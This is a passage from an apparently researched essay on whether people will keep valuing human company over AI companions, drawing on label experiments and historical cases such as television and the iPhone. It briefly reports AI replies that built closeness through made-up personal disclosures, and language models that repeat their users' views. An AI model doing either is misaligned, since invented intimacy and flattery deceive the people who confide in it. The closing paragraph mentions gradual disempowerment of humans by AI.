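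When the questions were personal and the students thought their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI (4.48) than to the real people (3.85). This was apparently because the AI's answers contained more personal disclosures, all of them made up. Telling students that their partner was an AI lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, whether a person or an AI had written the answers.

Closeness still grew almost as much over the personal questions when students thought they were talking to an AI (1.0 points) as when they thought they were talking to a human (1.2 points). So more than half of the final gap must have been there before those questions began. Students also wrote shorter answers when they thought they were talking to an AI, and those who wrote less felt less close, so they may have lost some closeness by making less effort.

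### What people choose when they know

In these experiments the researchers decided who got which label. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) instead let participants choose between human and AI replies and told them truthfully which was which. In three of the four studies, participants imagined events such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep, then drew a sympathetic reply from a deck marked "human" or one marked "AI". In the fourth, they asked for replies about events in their own lives.

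People chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, although on average they rated the AI's replies higher in every study. The quality of the human replies made only a small difference to the choice. When research assistants wrote the human replies, the AI's replies scored about 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale, and students chose the human 58% of the time. When the human replies were better, with some written by trained crisis responders, the gap shrank to 0.2 points, and a similar group of students chose the human 62% of the time.

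This preference is mild, though curiosity may have hidden some of it, since people who preferred humans might still have drawn from the AI deck for a change. In two of the studies, about a quarter of participants mostly chose the AI. Rubin's participants seem to have felt more strongly. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, some were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply when they could have had a chatbot's immediately.

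Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite preference in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Across three experiments, 63% to 76% of people said they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI than with another participant. In two of the experiments, participants then had a five-minute text conversation with either an AI or a person, assigned at random. People who preferred the AI expected a human to judge them more. Wenger's participants only had to read a reply, so they could receive human sympathy with less reason to fear a stranger's judgment.

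After the conversation, 70% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. Judging by the reported group sizes, about 68% of the first group and 62% of the second had wanted an AI beforehand. So talking to the AI barely changed the share who wanted an AI, while talking to a stranger cut it by about 17 percentage points, though the two questions were worded slightly differently. The strangers had turned out to be much less judgmental than people feared, so at least some of the preference for AI seems to have rested on a mistaken fear of people. This suggests a more hopeful outlook than Shi and colleagues' conclusion that such choices gradually lead people away from human connection.

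In both sets of experiments the human was a stranger, and Ruth and Carla do not confide in strangers. Someone who would never swap her sister for an AI may still have only a weak preference for humans in general over AIs.

### What the label may stand for

Even an experiment that changes only the label leaves doubt about whether people want humans as such. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that a label "does not supply evidence about the artifact; it supplies a category". People then infer other qualities from that category.

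Readers use a story's author label to guess how much effort went into it. In *Know Your Author* (2026), people read the same short stories under different labels. They guessed that a story had taken far less time to write if the label said AI, and they enjoyed stories more when they thought the writing had taken longer. Part of the preference for human work may therefore be a preference for effort, in which case an AI that spent a month on a story might benefit from it too.

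Wenger's participants thought the AI had made *more* effort than the humans, but they were comparing different texts, and the AI's were better. When the text is identical, people can judge effort only by the label, whereas a careful reply can make its author seem hard-working regardless of the label.

It also matters whether labels raise people's ratings of human work or lower their ratings of AI work. Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline found that people who knew the source favoured human work but didn't mark the AI's down, according to MIT Sloan. The first experiment by Festor and colleagues suggests the opposite, since unlabelled advice scored about as well as advice labelled human, and only the AI label lowered the score. But readers may have assumed that a person wrote the unlabelled advice. If people mark AI down because they distrust it, the gap could close as they get used to it, but familiarity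 with AI gives them no obvious reason to stop marking humans up.

People may also say they value human work without paying more for it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested this with 654 people and a short story that ChatGPT had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. They reported in Stuff (2025) that people said they preferred human stories, but most spent as much time and money on the story when they thought an AI had written it as when they thought a human had. This counts against Imas's forecast about the relational sector, which depends on what people will pay.

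The art prints that Imas and Graelin Mandel tested support the forecast better, because people bid real money for them. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI-made one. Imas told Patel that the number of copies made no difference for the AI print. That conflicts with the 21% figure, but in both accounts exclusivity matters more for human work.

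Imas thinks owning the only print feels like a connection with the artist. But buyers may just want something rare, and a human maker guarantees that better than an AI that could print another tomorrow. An AI that its owners deleted after it made a single picture would help separate the two explanations. Companions raise the same problem, because a friend can be at only one dinner at a time, while the model behind an AI companion may be talking to millions of people.

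### Whether the premium will last

To detect a trend, researchers would have to repeat the same experiment every few years on similar people. These studies don't form such a series, and comparing them by date is a poor substitute. In the 2026 experiments, the label effect was small for relationship advice and close to zero for short fiction, but those experiments didn't concern the reader's own troubles, whereas Rubin's earlier studies did.

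*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, by Dora Zhao (2025), is the closest thing to a repeat. It used a newer model and 272 people, and found a gap between the labels of 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. So the label mattered no less with the newer model. But this doesn't show that the premium is growing, because the difference could easily be chance and the new participants were much older. Half of them were over 46, while Rubin's averaged 28.

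Festor and colleagues suggest that people may have become used to AI and so care less about the label. Their second experiment counts against this, because some of the effect appeared when they made the label more noticeable. Results from a single year also can't show that people have changed.

The evidence on attitudes is better. In both Yin's experiment and *Know Your Author*, people who viewed AI favourably penalised it less. Wakslak wondered whether the penalty would shrink as more people came to like AI. It might, but those who like AI now may never have cared much who wrote the words, so comparing them with other people doesn't show what happens when one person's attitude changes.

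The month-long ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues comes closer to doing so, because they also asked participants before and after whether they would choose an AI, a human or both for talking about personal matters. Shi and colleagues report that these preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, though only when the conversations had turned personal. So use can weaken a stated preference for people within a month. But people also learn from good conversations that the AI is good, which would change Ruth's preference but need not change Carla's.

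We lack good trend data on therapy, teaching, care and romance, the relationships that matter most. A useful survey would ask every year whether people would still choose a human if an AI did equally well. The experiments also don't settle how the premium differs between countries. Kleinert's participants were all students in Germany, for example, and Wenger's undergraduates all attended one American university.

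People could stop valuing human-written messages more highly even if nobody warms to AI. Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, warns in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that perceived sincerity may begin to disappear as people start to assume that every message is AI-generated. Carla would then have no reason to treasure a kind email, because she couldn't be sure that her friend had written it, but she might value a visit more than ever. However, Zhao's participants did not clearly rate human replies lower when they suspected that an AI had helped. Perhaps people now accept such help as long as a person sends the message, though Zhao's sample was too small to be sure.

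### Why it might matter that someone is human

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. He argued that we would not want to plug in for life, because we want to do things, not just feel as if we are doing them. Friendship seems similar. A man who learned that a machine had written ten years of letters from his best friend would feel cheated, even though the words in the letters were the same as before.

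Some psychologists think such facts matter less than people suppose. Wenger and colleagues describe the view that sympathy only has to make the recipient feel understood and cared for, which an AI can do without getting tired or charging by the hour. This is a good argument for offering a chatbot to someone who has nobody. It's less convincing as an explanation of what people want, since the man with the letters had felt cared for all along.

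He thought there was somebody at the other end. When a friend says she is sorry, she feels something, and most people assume that a chatbot doesn't. This reason for preferring people has the most experimental support. In Zhao's replication, the label made no clear difference to how well people thought the author understood them, but it did affect whether they thought the author shared their feelings and cared about them.

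People also like to be chosen by someone who could have refused. *Why Your Brain Doesn't Trust Robot Hugs* (2026), a blog post, summarises Perry's version of this idea. If a colleague comforts you after a bad review, you learn that she is on your side and may support you next time. A chatbot comforts everyone, so you can't learn from its sympathy whether anyone is on your side.

Friends also need each other. They lend each other money and help each other move house, and many people want to be needed as much as they want help. People can also hold each other to account. A nurse who promises to come back at six and doesn't can be made to answer for it. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* discusses work by the philosopher Kreitmair, who distinguishes the expression of empathy in medicine from mutual recognition and responsibility.

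Two old friends also know that they will both die. Each gives the other part of the only life they have, and when one talks about a frightening medical scan, the other knows they may face one too. An AI with a backup copy doesn't face that risk and gives up nothing comparable by staying to talk.

Each of these is a reason to want something that humans have and current AIs seem to lack, such as feelings or a limited life, rather than a reason to want a human *as such*. AIs won't gain these things just by getting better at conversation, so the preference for humans could last through a great deal of progress in AI. But it could weaken if people changed their minds about what AIs are. Only someone who wants a human because they are human, much as a father prefers his own daughter to a cleverer child, would keep that preference whatever they learned about AIs.

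### If people came to think that AIs are conscious

Of the reasons for preferring humans, the feeling that nobody is there would disappear first. Experimenters could test how much the preference depends on this feeling by adding a third group to Rubin's design, consisting of people who already believe that the AI is conscious. If the label gap mostly disappeared for them, many people who now prefer humans would turn out to want a mind of any kind. The test wouldn't be perfect, because this group may differ from the other participants in more than that belief. Even a conscious AI might be bored by its user, or say kind things only because a company had trained it to.

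Consciousness alone would do little to help an AI companion satisfy a person's wish to be chosen. An AI that has to accept every user doesn't choose any of them, and if it were conscious, it would seem more like a captive than a friend. Some users might find that uncomfortable enough to go back to people. Even an AI that could refuse users would give up little by accepting one, as long as it could hold thousands of conversations at once.

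An AI companion's need for its user could become real. A conscious companion might fear deletion, and a subscriber would be keeping it alive. The guilt that De Freitas expects users to feel would then be more justified.

Shared mortality would remain a reason to prefer human companions even if people came to believe that AIs were conscious, since a conscious AI could still have a backup. The reason would weaken if people stopped dying, as in the future Trammell described to Patel, because the time two friends gave each other would no longer come out of a limited life.

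A preference for humans simply because they are human would also survive in principle, but it might become harder to admit. Today nobody has to apologise for preferring a person's company to a chatbot's. If most people believed that AIs had feelings, rejecting one only because it wasn't human could start to look like prejudice, and some parents might teach their children not to do it. Other parents would call it loyalty and teach their children to favour humans.

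## What earlier technologies did to social preferences

Nobody has had a modern AI companion for more than a few years, so the experiments can't show how having one for thirty years affects someone. Television, the contraceptive pill and the internet have all been around that long. But anyone can pick a historical case that suits their view, as when a pessimist about AI companions cites television or an optimist cites chess. The most useful cases are natural experiments, in which an accident of politics or geography brings a technology to some people years before it reaches others much like them.

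### Soap operas and smaller families

Brazil's fertility rate fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000. The government never tried to lower it, and for a time it was illegal to advertise contraceptives. But television spread during the same period, from 8% of households in 1970 to 81% in 1991, and most of the country watched the evening soap operas, or novelas, of a single network, Rede Globo. In the 115 novelas that La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) studied in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one.

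Globo's television signal reached different parts of Brazil in different years, partly because governments handed out broadcasting licences as political favours. Births in an area fell after the signal arrived but not before. According to the published version of the study, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), a woman within range was 0.5 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year, or 5% of the average probability. An extra 1.6 years of schooling is associated with a similar difference. On this estimate, Globo would account for about 7% of the overall fall in fertility.

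The stories seem to have mattered more than access to television itself. Parents within range of the signal were more likely to name babies after characters in that year's novelas. A rival network that showed imported programmes from Mexico and the United States had no significant effect on births. Women close in age to the heroines responded most, and the effect appeared only from the age of 25, so women were stopping childbearing earlier rather than delaying it.

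This is good evidence that entertainment can change something as personal as family size within a few years. It is weaker evidence about what people want, because census data measure births rather than how many children people would like. Some viewers may have always wanted a small family and learned from the novelas that it was respectable. The economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster surveyed attitudes in 180 Indian villages between 2001 and 2003. In the 21 villages that got cable television during the survey, women became less accepting of wife-beating and their preference for sons over daughters weakened, so stated attitudes can change quickly too. Nobody has tested whether families would grow again if Globo went off the air, and Brazilian fertility has continued to fall.

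### Television and the village meeting

*Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (Olken, 2009) compares more than 600 villages in Java, where mountains block television signals to some villages and not to others. For each extra channel their village could receive, villagers spent 14 more minutes a day on television and radio. Each extra channel also went with about 7% fewer social groups, or roughly 12 of the average village's 179, and the typical adult took part in about 4% fewer kinds of activity. Neighbourhood associations, school committees and savings clubs were among the worst affected, and villagers didn't compensate by getting together informally more often.

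National data showed a similar effect. Most of Indonesia had one government television channel until 1993, when private stations began to spread unevenly across the country. By 2003, each additional channel had lowered a person's chance of taking part in any social organisation over three months by 2.4 percentage points. Villages with better reception still had fewer groups a decade after private television began, so the change was more than a passing craze.

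An extra 14 minutes a day is over an hour and a half a week. Villagers went to about one meeting a week, so if a meeting lasts two hours and attendance fell by the same 4%, each villager gave up about five minutes of meetings a week. Most of the new viewing and listening must have replaced something other than meetings, and some of it was probably social too, since families and neighbours often watch together.

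Olken also found that villagers with better reception trusted other people less, which suggests that television did more than take up their time. Trust is the study's closest measure of whether people wanted each other's company, but it is not a close one. The villages still seem to have managed their affairs well enough. Fewer people attended meetings about a local road project, but just as many spoke up at them, and no more money went missing.

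### Contraception and the rules about sex

About 6% of American women in 1900 had had sex before marriage by the age of 19, compared with about 75% a century later. *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Jeremy Greenwood and Nezih Guner, 2014) reports these figures and offers an economic explanation. When sex often led to pregnancy, and unmarried mothers faced poverty and disgrace, parents and churches had good reason to make girls ashamed of premarital sex. Better contraception reduced the risk of pregnancy, so parents had less reason to teach that shame.

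Opinion about premarital sex changed later than behaviour. In 1968 only 15% of American women had a permissive attitude to it, though about 40% of 19-year-old women had already had premarital sex. By 1983 the figures were 45% and 73%, so the 1968 polls would have been a poor forecast. The young Americans who told Pew that chatbots hurt people who use them out of loneliness may also think differently once most of their friends have used chatbots that way.

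The three economists used a mathematical model adjusted to fit the historical record, not a natural experiment, and many other things changed over the same century, including cars, cities and the education of girls. The rule they studied also protected people from a particular danger, and it weakened when that danger declined. If people object to AI companions because they think the companions leave users isolated, that objection should fade in the same way if users turn out to have plenty of friends, and it may harden if they don't.

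### A warning that its authors revised

In the mid-1990s the psychologist Robert Kraut and colleagues gave computers and internet connections to households in Pittsburgh and followed 169 people through their first year or two online. Heavier users talked less with their families, had slightly fewer friends, and became lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called their 1998 article *Internet Paradox* because this happened even though people used the internet mainly to communicate.

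*Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002) followed up the original participants and found that most of the harm had disappeared. In a new sample of people who had recently bought a computer or a television, those who used the internet more tended to have better social lives. Extraverts and people with plenty of support benefited most, while introverts and people with little support did worse.

So an apparent loss of company reversed within about three years. The first study had no comparison group, so the internet may not have caused all of the loss. The internet had also changed, with far more of the users' friends and relatives online by 2000. Studies of AI companions are at the same early stage and could go out of date just as quickly. But internet users' results improved partly because each new user was one more person to write to, and a chatbot doesn't put its users in touch with anyone new,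 however many people adopt it.

### The iPhone and the fall in births

American births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 stayed between about 65 and 70 from 1980 to 2007. By 2024 they had dropped to 54, and Sherwood News' *Could the iPhone be to blame for America's plunging birth rate?* gives a provisional figure of 53.1 for 2025. Economists first blamed the Great Recession, but births did not recover with the economy. In *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, Myers and Hooper (2026) attribute much of the early fall to the iPhone, which went on sale in June 2007.

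Until February 2011, iPhones in the United States worked only with an AT&T contract, so Myers and Hooper compared 914 counties where AT&T covered more than 90% of the population with 1,399 where it covered less than 10%. Teenage births fell by 26.0% in the high-coverage counties and 13.8% in the low-coverage ones.

The covered counties were much more urban, however, and births might have fallen faster in cities anyway. The researchers allowed for this in two ways. One gave extra weight to uncovered counties with a similar mix of people, and the other to uncovered counties whose births had followed a similar path before 2007. The table shows the estimated effect of iPhone access on births, averaged over 2008 to 2011.

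| Age of mother | Counties matched on population | Counties matched on earlier births |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | −4.5% | −8.0% |
| 20–24 | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| 25–29 | −1.0% (could be chance) | −1.3% |
| 30–34 | −2.7% | −3.6% |

Applied to the whole country, these estimates imply that the iPhone caused between 33% and 52% of the fall in the birth rate from 2007 to 2011.

The best argument for believing them comes from other networks. Verizon and Sprint also had fast mobile data, but at first they sold neither the iPhone nor any other modern smartphone. In 2008 and 2009, their coverage had no effect on young women's births. Both then began selling Android phones, and by 2011 teenage births were about 3% lower than expected where Verizon had coverage and 8% lower where Sprint did. If good phone coverage were only a sign of a prosperous, urban county, it should have been associated with falling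 births from the start.

The demographer Jenn Dowd is unconvinced. In *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, Dowd points out that AT&T built its network where it expected to make money, so the rollout was hardly a natural experiment. Median household income was about $74,000 in the covered counties and $56,300 in the uncovered ones. So few rural counties resembled the covered ones that the first method had an effective sample of only 77 comparison counties. The housing crash of the same years also hit urban areas hardest. Dowd suggests checking whether AT&T coverage predicts foreclosures as well as births. If it does, the study may have picked up the recession's effect on births.

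An earlier finding of this kind did not hold up. Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine found that the MTV series *16 and Pregnant* had substantially reduced teenage births, by comparing places where more and fewer people already watched MTV. In *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner allowed for different trends in places with different ethnic mixes or unemployment rates, and the effect vanished. Kahn-Lang and Lang (2018) concluded that researchers must explain why the two groups differed initially and why that difference would not have affected later trends. Similar earlier trends are encouraging but not sufficient. Theodore Joyce also calls the iPhone's role in the birth rate speculative, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Smartphones Might Be Playing a Role*, partly because teenage births had been falling since the 1990s.

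The size of the effect is also hard to believe. In May 2011, only about one in seven people aged 20 to 24 in the covered counties owned an iPhone. If couples formed at random, about 27% of them would have included at least one owner. The higher estimate for 2011 is that births at that age fell by 10% overall, which would require a 37% fall among those couples. For teenagers, the corresponding estimates are 40% to 56%. Yet the App Store had launched only in July 2008, and Instagram in October 2010. Myers and Hooper reply that a phone also affects its owner's friends, because when a party doesn't happen, nobody can go to it. That could be true, but the study contains no evidence on parties.

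In *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era*, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026) find that teenage births began to fall faster in many countries at about the time smartphones arrived. In England and Wales, pregnancies among under-18s fell by 1.3% a year before 2007 and by 8.9% a year afterwards. The decline also sped up in Australia, which had no recession in 2008–2009, so the recession alone is unlikely to explain the change. The two economists treat the iPhone as a marker for everything that arrived with it, and they think phones accelerated a decline that had started for other reasons.

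They also report no comparable response among women over 25, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. They compared each age group's birth rate with the country's overall rate, and women over 25 have most of the babies, so their rate could hardly diverge from the overall one.

A critic in Reason (2026) objected that birth rates were falling long before smartphones existed. That is a fair point about teenagers and much of the world, but the overall American rate had been roughly level for 27 years. Phones probably reduced births among the young, but I would not rely on the estimate that they caused a third to a half of the American decline.

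### Fewer births without less sex

Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that phones made people want each other less. Births fell most among teenagers, but in national surveys the share of women aged 15 to 19 who had had sex in the past month barely changed, from 24% in 2002 to 25% in 2017–2019. The share who had recently had sex without contraception fell from 4.6% to 1.6%. Phones may have contributed to this by making it easier to look up contraceptives, which is one of the possible explanations Myers and Hooper list.

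The pattern among older women fits the gloomier explanation better. Among women aged 25 to 29, the share who had had sex in the past month fell from 75% to 61%. Myers and Hooper suggest that phones took up time when people might have met, and that pornography replaced some sex with partners, but they can't link either trend to AT&T's map. Myers writes in ProMarket's *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026) that the study shows that the iPhone affected births, but not exactly how it did so.

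Stated wishes seem to have changed as well. In a 2025 podcast, Rodriguez and Wiblin cited Financial Times figures that 61% of young Americans in 1993 thought having children was an important part of a flourishing life, compared with 26% now. They also said that the share of Europeans aged 25 to 35 in a relationship had dropped from 67% in 1990 to 53.5%. Both comparisons start well before the smartphone, so it can't have caused all of either change. Wiblin's account, which doesn't require anyone to decide against having children, is that people who spend more time on their phones meet fewer possible partners, and may then lose some of their interest in dating or their ease with strangers.

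### Where the time with friends went

In the American Time Use Survey, people recount the previous day and say who was with them. Between 2003 and 2024, the time that those aged 15 to 19 spent with friends outside work and class fell from 141 minutes a day to 43. It fell from 107 to 49 minutes at ages 20 to 24, and from 65 to 34 at ages 25 to 29. On Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's narrower measure, teenagers' socialising fell from 68 minutes in 2003 to 38 in 2019, while their leisure time on computers rose from 22 to 96. Teenagers cut the time they spent just hanging around together, while organised activities such as sport held up.

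These are large changes for a span of about 20 years, and so far they haven't reversed. But there is no comparison group. Myers and Hooper tried to supply one by applying the AT&T method to the survey. They estimated that the iPhone cut teenagers' time with friends by about 20%, but the survey had too few respondents to distinguish this result from chance (p = 0.23).

The survey also counts only people who are physically present. A girl who spends the evening messaging her best friend is recorded as alone, and so is a boy who plays an online game with five classmates. Some of the missing time with friends has moved onto the phone. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo argue in a second paper, *Wide and Shallow* (2026), that digital contact favours many weak ties over a few deep ones. If so, young people may still be in touch with a lot of people but have fewer close friends.

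Whether the change could reverse depends on why it happened. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's model has a tipping point, like the earlier illustration of AI companions. Phones got cheaper and better until enough teenagers used them that the park emptied. Making phones slightly less attractive would not bring the teenagers back.

People who give up a technology on their own can still recover some of their earlier social habits. In an experiment published in 2020, economists led by Hunt Allcott paid people to give up Facebook for four weeks, and the participants spent more time with friends and family in person. Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they took AI away. Both results suggest that people still wanted company even though their habits had changed.

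### When a machine can match the original

Television and phones never offered a perfect copy of a friend. In a few other markets, a machine came to equal or beat what people had valued, and we can see what happened to demand for the original.

Chess is the most encouraging example. As Trammell pointed out, people would still rather watch humans than computers that play better. Broadcasters show the computer's evaluation on the screen, so viewers know that the world champion has blundered before the champion does. Players who secretly consult a computer get banned, because the moves are worth watching only if a person found them.

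Recorded music did more damage. When sound films arrived in the late 1920s, most of the roughly 20,000 musicians who had accompanied silent films in American cinemas permanently lost that work within a few years. Concerts survived, and the economist Alan Krueger calculated in *Rockonomics* (2019) that the average American ticket rose in price by more than 400% between 1981 and 2018, while prices in general rose by about 160%. But the top 1% of performers also increased their share of concert revenue, from 26% in 1982 to 60% in 2017. Nearly all the music people hear today is recorded, so people can pay a high premium for live performance and still spend very little of their time on it. Trammell's example of Mongolian singers shows the same pattern over a longer period.

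Diamonds show what can happen when people value where a thing came from, though they involve no human company. A laboratory diamond is the same material as a mined one, and nobody can tell them apart by eye. According to surveys by the wedding website The Knot, laboratory stones made up 12% of the centre stones in American engagement rings in 2019 and 52% in 2024. As production grew, their price fell from perhaps four-fifths that of similar mined stones in the mid-2010s to about a fifth by the mid-2020s.

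This means the premium for a mined stone rose. A buyer who insisted on one used to pay about a quarter more and now pays about five times as much, but most couples no longer insist on one. Mined stones have also lost value since 2022, so the remaining buyers aren't bidding up the price. Imas's theory requires people both to keep choosing the human version and to value it more, and a high price ratio shows only that some people do.

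### Why some premiums held

Chess fans and concertgoers come to watch a person perform, so a machine doesn't give them what they want, even if it is cheaper. People in silent cinemas wanted music to go with the film, and most didn't care who played it. Couples buying an engagement ring want it to sparkle and to show other people that they are engaged, and a laboratory-grown stone does both.

Such a rule is easy to come up with after the event, so it should be tested on a case that wasn't used to make it. Cheap quartz watches kept better time than mechanical ones and wiped out about two thirds of jobs in the Swiss watch industry between 1970 and the mid-1980s. The rule would predict that, since people bought watches to tell the time. It would not obviously predict that mechanical watches would return as luxuries, for buyers who wanted something other than timekeeping. They now earn the Swiss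 far more than quartz watches do, though they are a minority of the watches sold. So a premium can collapse and recover, at least among people rich enough to pay for it.

Friendship has a bit of both kinds. Someone who rings a friend to ask which boiler to buy wants an answer, and a chatbot may well give a better one. Someone who wants that particular friend at her wedding is more like the chess fan. If the rule is any guide, AI will replace friends first for advice and idle chat, and last for occasions like weddings. But friends often come to matter enough to invite to a wedding through years of such advice and chat.

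### An AI companion answers back

Earlier media are a limited guide to the effects of AI companions because none of them could take the other side of a conversation. Telephones, the early internet and most of what people do on smartphones connect them to other people, while television shows them stories about people. Lonely television viewers still had a reason to go out, because television couldn't talk with them. An AI companion can meet some of the same need that a friend does, so I expect it to replace more time with other people per hour of use than television did.

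An AI companion can also spread more easily than a phone because it works well even if nobody else has one. A phone is a poor way to keep up with friends until they have one too, which is why Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's model has a tipping point.

Other differences point the other way. Millions of Brazilians watched the same novela on the same night and could talk about it the next day, which must have helped to make small families seem normal. Every user of an AI companion has a different conversation, usually in private, so there is no shared plot to copy. Unlike a soap opera, a companion could also urge its user to phone her sister, if the company that made it wanted it to.

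The choice of cases matters too. Researchers tend to study a technology when they suspect it of doing harm, and findings of harm get more attention than findings that little changed. The household telephone is a less dramatic case. The sociologist Claude Fischer found that Americans before 1940 mostly used it to keep up with people they already knew, and that it did little to disrupt local life. Optimists, meanwhile, often cite chess because it turned out so well, and rarely mention the cinema musicians, who fared badly.

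With those cases included, the evidence on balance suggests that AI companions will take a fair amount of people's time without destroying the wish for human company. New technology repeatedly changed people's habits, usually within a decade, and most of the changes lasted. None of the cases shows people ceasing to want one another's company, but that is partly because hardly anybody measured it, so the evidence that habits will change is much better than the evidence that this wish will survive. The case of contraception worries me most, because the disapproval of 1968 looked solid but gave way within 15 years, after young people had already stopped acting on it.

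## How the young learn whose company to want

Today's adults learned to want other people's company when no other kind was available. Children born now will grow up with AI companions as an alternative, and they will learn part of what they think about AI companions from the companions themselves.

### Parents, classmates and everyone else

In the 1970s the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman began to describe the spread of ideas with equations like those for genes and epidemics. In 1982 they and their colleagues published a survey of Stanford students, who resembled their parents closely in religion and politics but much less in everyday tastes and habits. Accents are an extreme example of children differing from their parents, since the children of immigrants usually end up talking like their classmates.

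Children could learn a preference for human company mainly from their parents or from their friends. If a family treats it as a principle, as some treat observing the Sabbath, the children may well keep the preference. If it only affects how a ten-year-old spends a rainy Saturday, her friends will probably influence her more than her parents do.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, in their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, asked whom learners choose to copy. A child might copy whatever seems to work, whoever has prestige, or whatever most people do. If 60% of a class prefer human friends, a newcomer who copies the majority is more than 60% likely to prefer them too. Conformity therefore protects the preference while most children have it, but speeds its decline once fewer than half do.

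Parents can resist a shift towards AI companions. The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier assumed that parents want the best for their children but judge it by their own tastes, so they put effort into passing those tastes on. They put in less when their children would pick up the same tastes from the neighbours. In this model, minority tastes survive because the parents who hold them try harder. A mother who dislikes AI companions needn't do much while all her son's friends play football after school, but she may do a lot once half of them go home to talk to an AI. Parents would then defend the preference for human company most strongly as it became rare, provided that they noticed in time.

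### What lasts for centuries and what goes in a generation

During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many German towns blamed their Jewish neighbours for the plague and killed them. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that attacks on Jews in the 1920s were more common in those towns than in others, as were votes for the Nazis. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration, presumably because children there met more people who had learned different attitudes.

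Values can also persist after a family emigrates. Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli studied women born and raised in the United States whose parents were immigrants. Those whose parents came from countries where more women had jobs worked more themselves.

Other values change within a lifetime. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to about 70% in 2021. That rise was too fast for the deaths of older people to explain, so many adults must have changed their minds.

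Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn offer one explanation of why some peoples keep their traditions longer than others. People whose ancestors lived with a climate that varied a lot between generations care less about tradition today. When conditions change, what worked for the grandparents is a poor guide. If that is right, children who see AI change every few months have good reason to discount their parents' advice about it.

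The examples that lasted for centuries may also make the preference for humans look more secure than it is. People have wanted company for a very long time, but nobody has had to teach a child to choose people over a talking machine that is good company. Parents therefore have no custom or commandment about this to pass on, and will have to make one up.

### Fewer relatives in the conversation

The psychologist Lesley Newson and colleagues proposed in 2005 that relatives play a special role in maintaining family norms. People gain in evolutionary terms when their relatives have children, so an aunt is more likely than a colleague to ask a woman of thirty whether she has met anyone. Where most of a person's acquaintances are kin, such remarks establish a norm. People in towns spend their days among schoolmates and colleagues, so they hear fewer of these remarks, and the norm weakens over generations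 without anyone arguing against it.

In role-play studies published in 2007, Newson's team found some support for the idea that people give relatives different advice about having children than they give non-relatives. This is weak evidence for a theory about two centuries of history, during which incomes, schooling and contraception also changed.

If Newson is right, though, AI could weaken family norms even if people spend as much time with relatives as before. Suppose that 10 of a girl's 40 conversations each week are with relatives. If she adds 40 conversations with an AI, the relatives' share drops from 25% to 12.5%. An AI doesn't hope for grandchildren, and whether it asks if she has met anyone depends on how a company trained it.

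### AI as something to learn from

Children have long picked up values from books and films, but people made those. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues argue in *Machine Culture* that AI now affects all three parts of cultural evolution: which ideas exist, how they pass between minds, and which of them spread.

A clear example of AI adding new ideas comes from the board game Go. Professional players' decisions had barely improved between 1950 and 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with moves that hardly any human would have made. Players then improved suddenly, copying some of AlphaGo's moves and inventing others that resembled neither its play nor the old human style. An AI could find ways of keeping someone company that no friend has tried, and people might then expect them of friends. But friendship has no score, as Go does, to show which ideas are better.

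AI also affects whom people learn from. Many recommendation systems find users with similar tastes and show each of them what the others liked. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) points out that an algorithm then determines whose judgement people rely on. A lonely boy who watches one video about an AI girlfriend may soon see dozens by people who are happy with theirs.

People also influence AIs by choosing between them and rating their answers during training. Brinkmann and colleagues note that language models have picked up a tendency to repeat their users' views. A model that does this may teach children little beyond what the people around them already believe.

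AI might matter even if it makes up only a small part of a child's company. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a few bots with very simple behaviour helped whole groups of people coordinate or cooperate. But those people were playing games with clear rules, not choosing friends.

### When ideas no longer need people

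For most of history an idea could last only if people passed it on. Kulveit, in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, argues that this limited how much a lasting idea could harm people. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, had a vision that the ancestors would return and drive out the British if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain. About 40,000 people starved after the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and nobody seems to hold the belief today.

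Kulveit compares such beliefs to diseases. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly stops spreading, but this protects only the species it depends on. A virus that spreads mainly among bats can keep spreading however deadly it is to humans. In 2024 Google's AI recommended putting glue in pizza sauce, based on an old Reddit joke. A journalist tried it and wrote about it, and AIs were soon citing the article. Kulveit fears that if ideas can circulate among AIs like this, they could persist however much they harm people. The argument is part of a wider worry, called gradual disempowerment, that people could slowly lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI seizing power.

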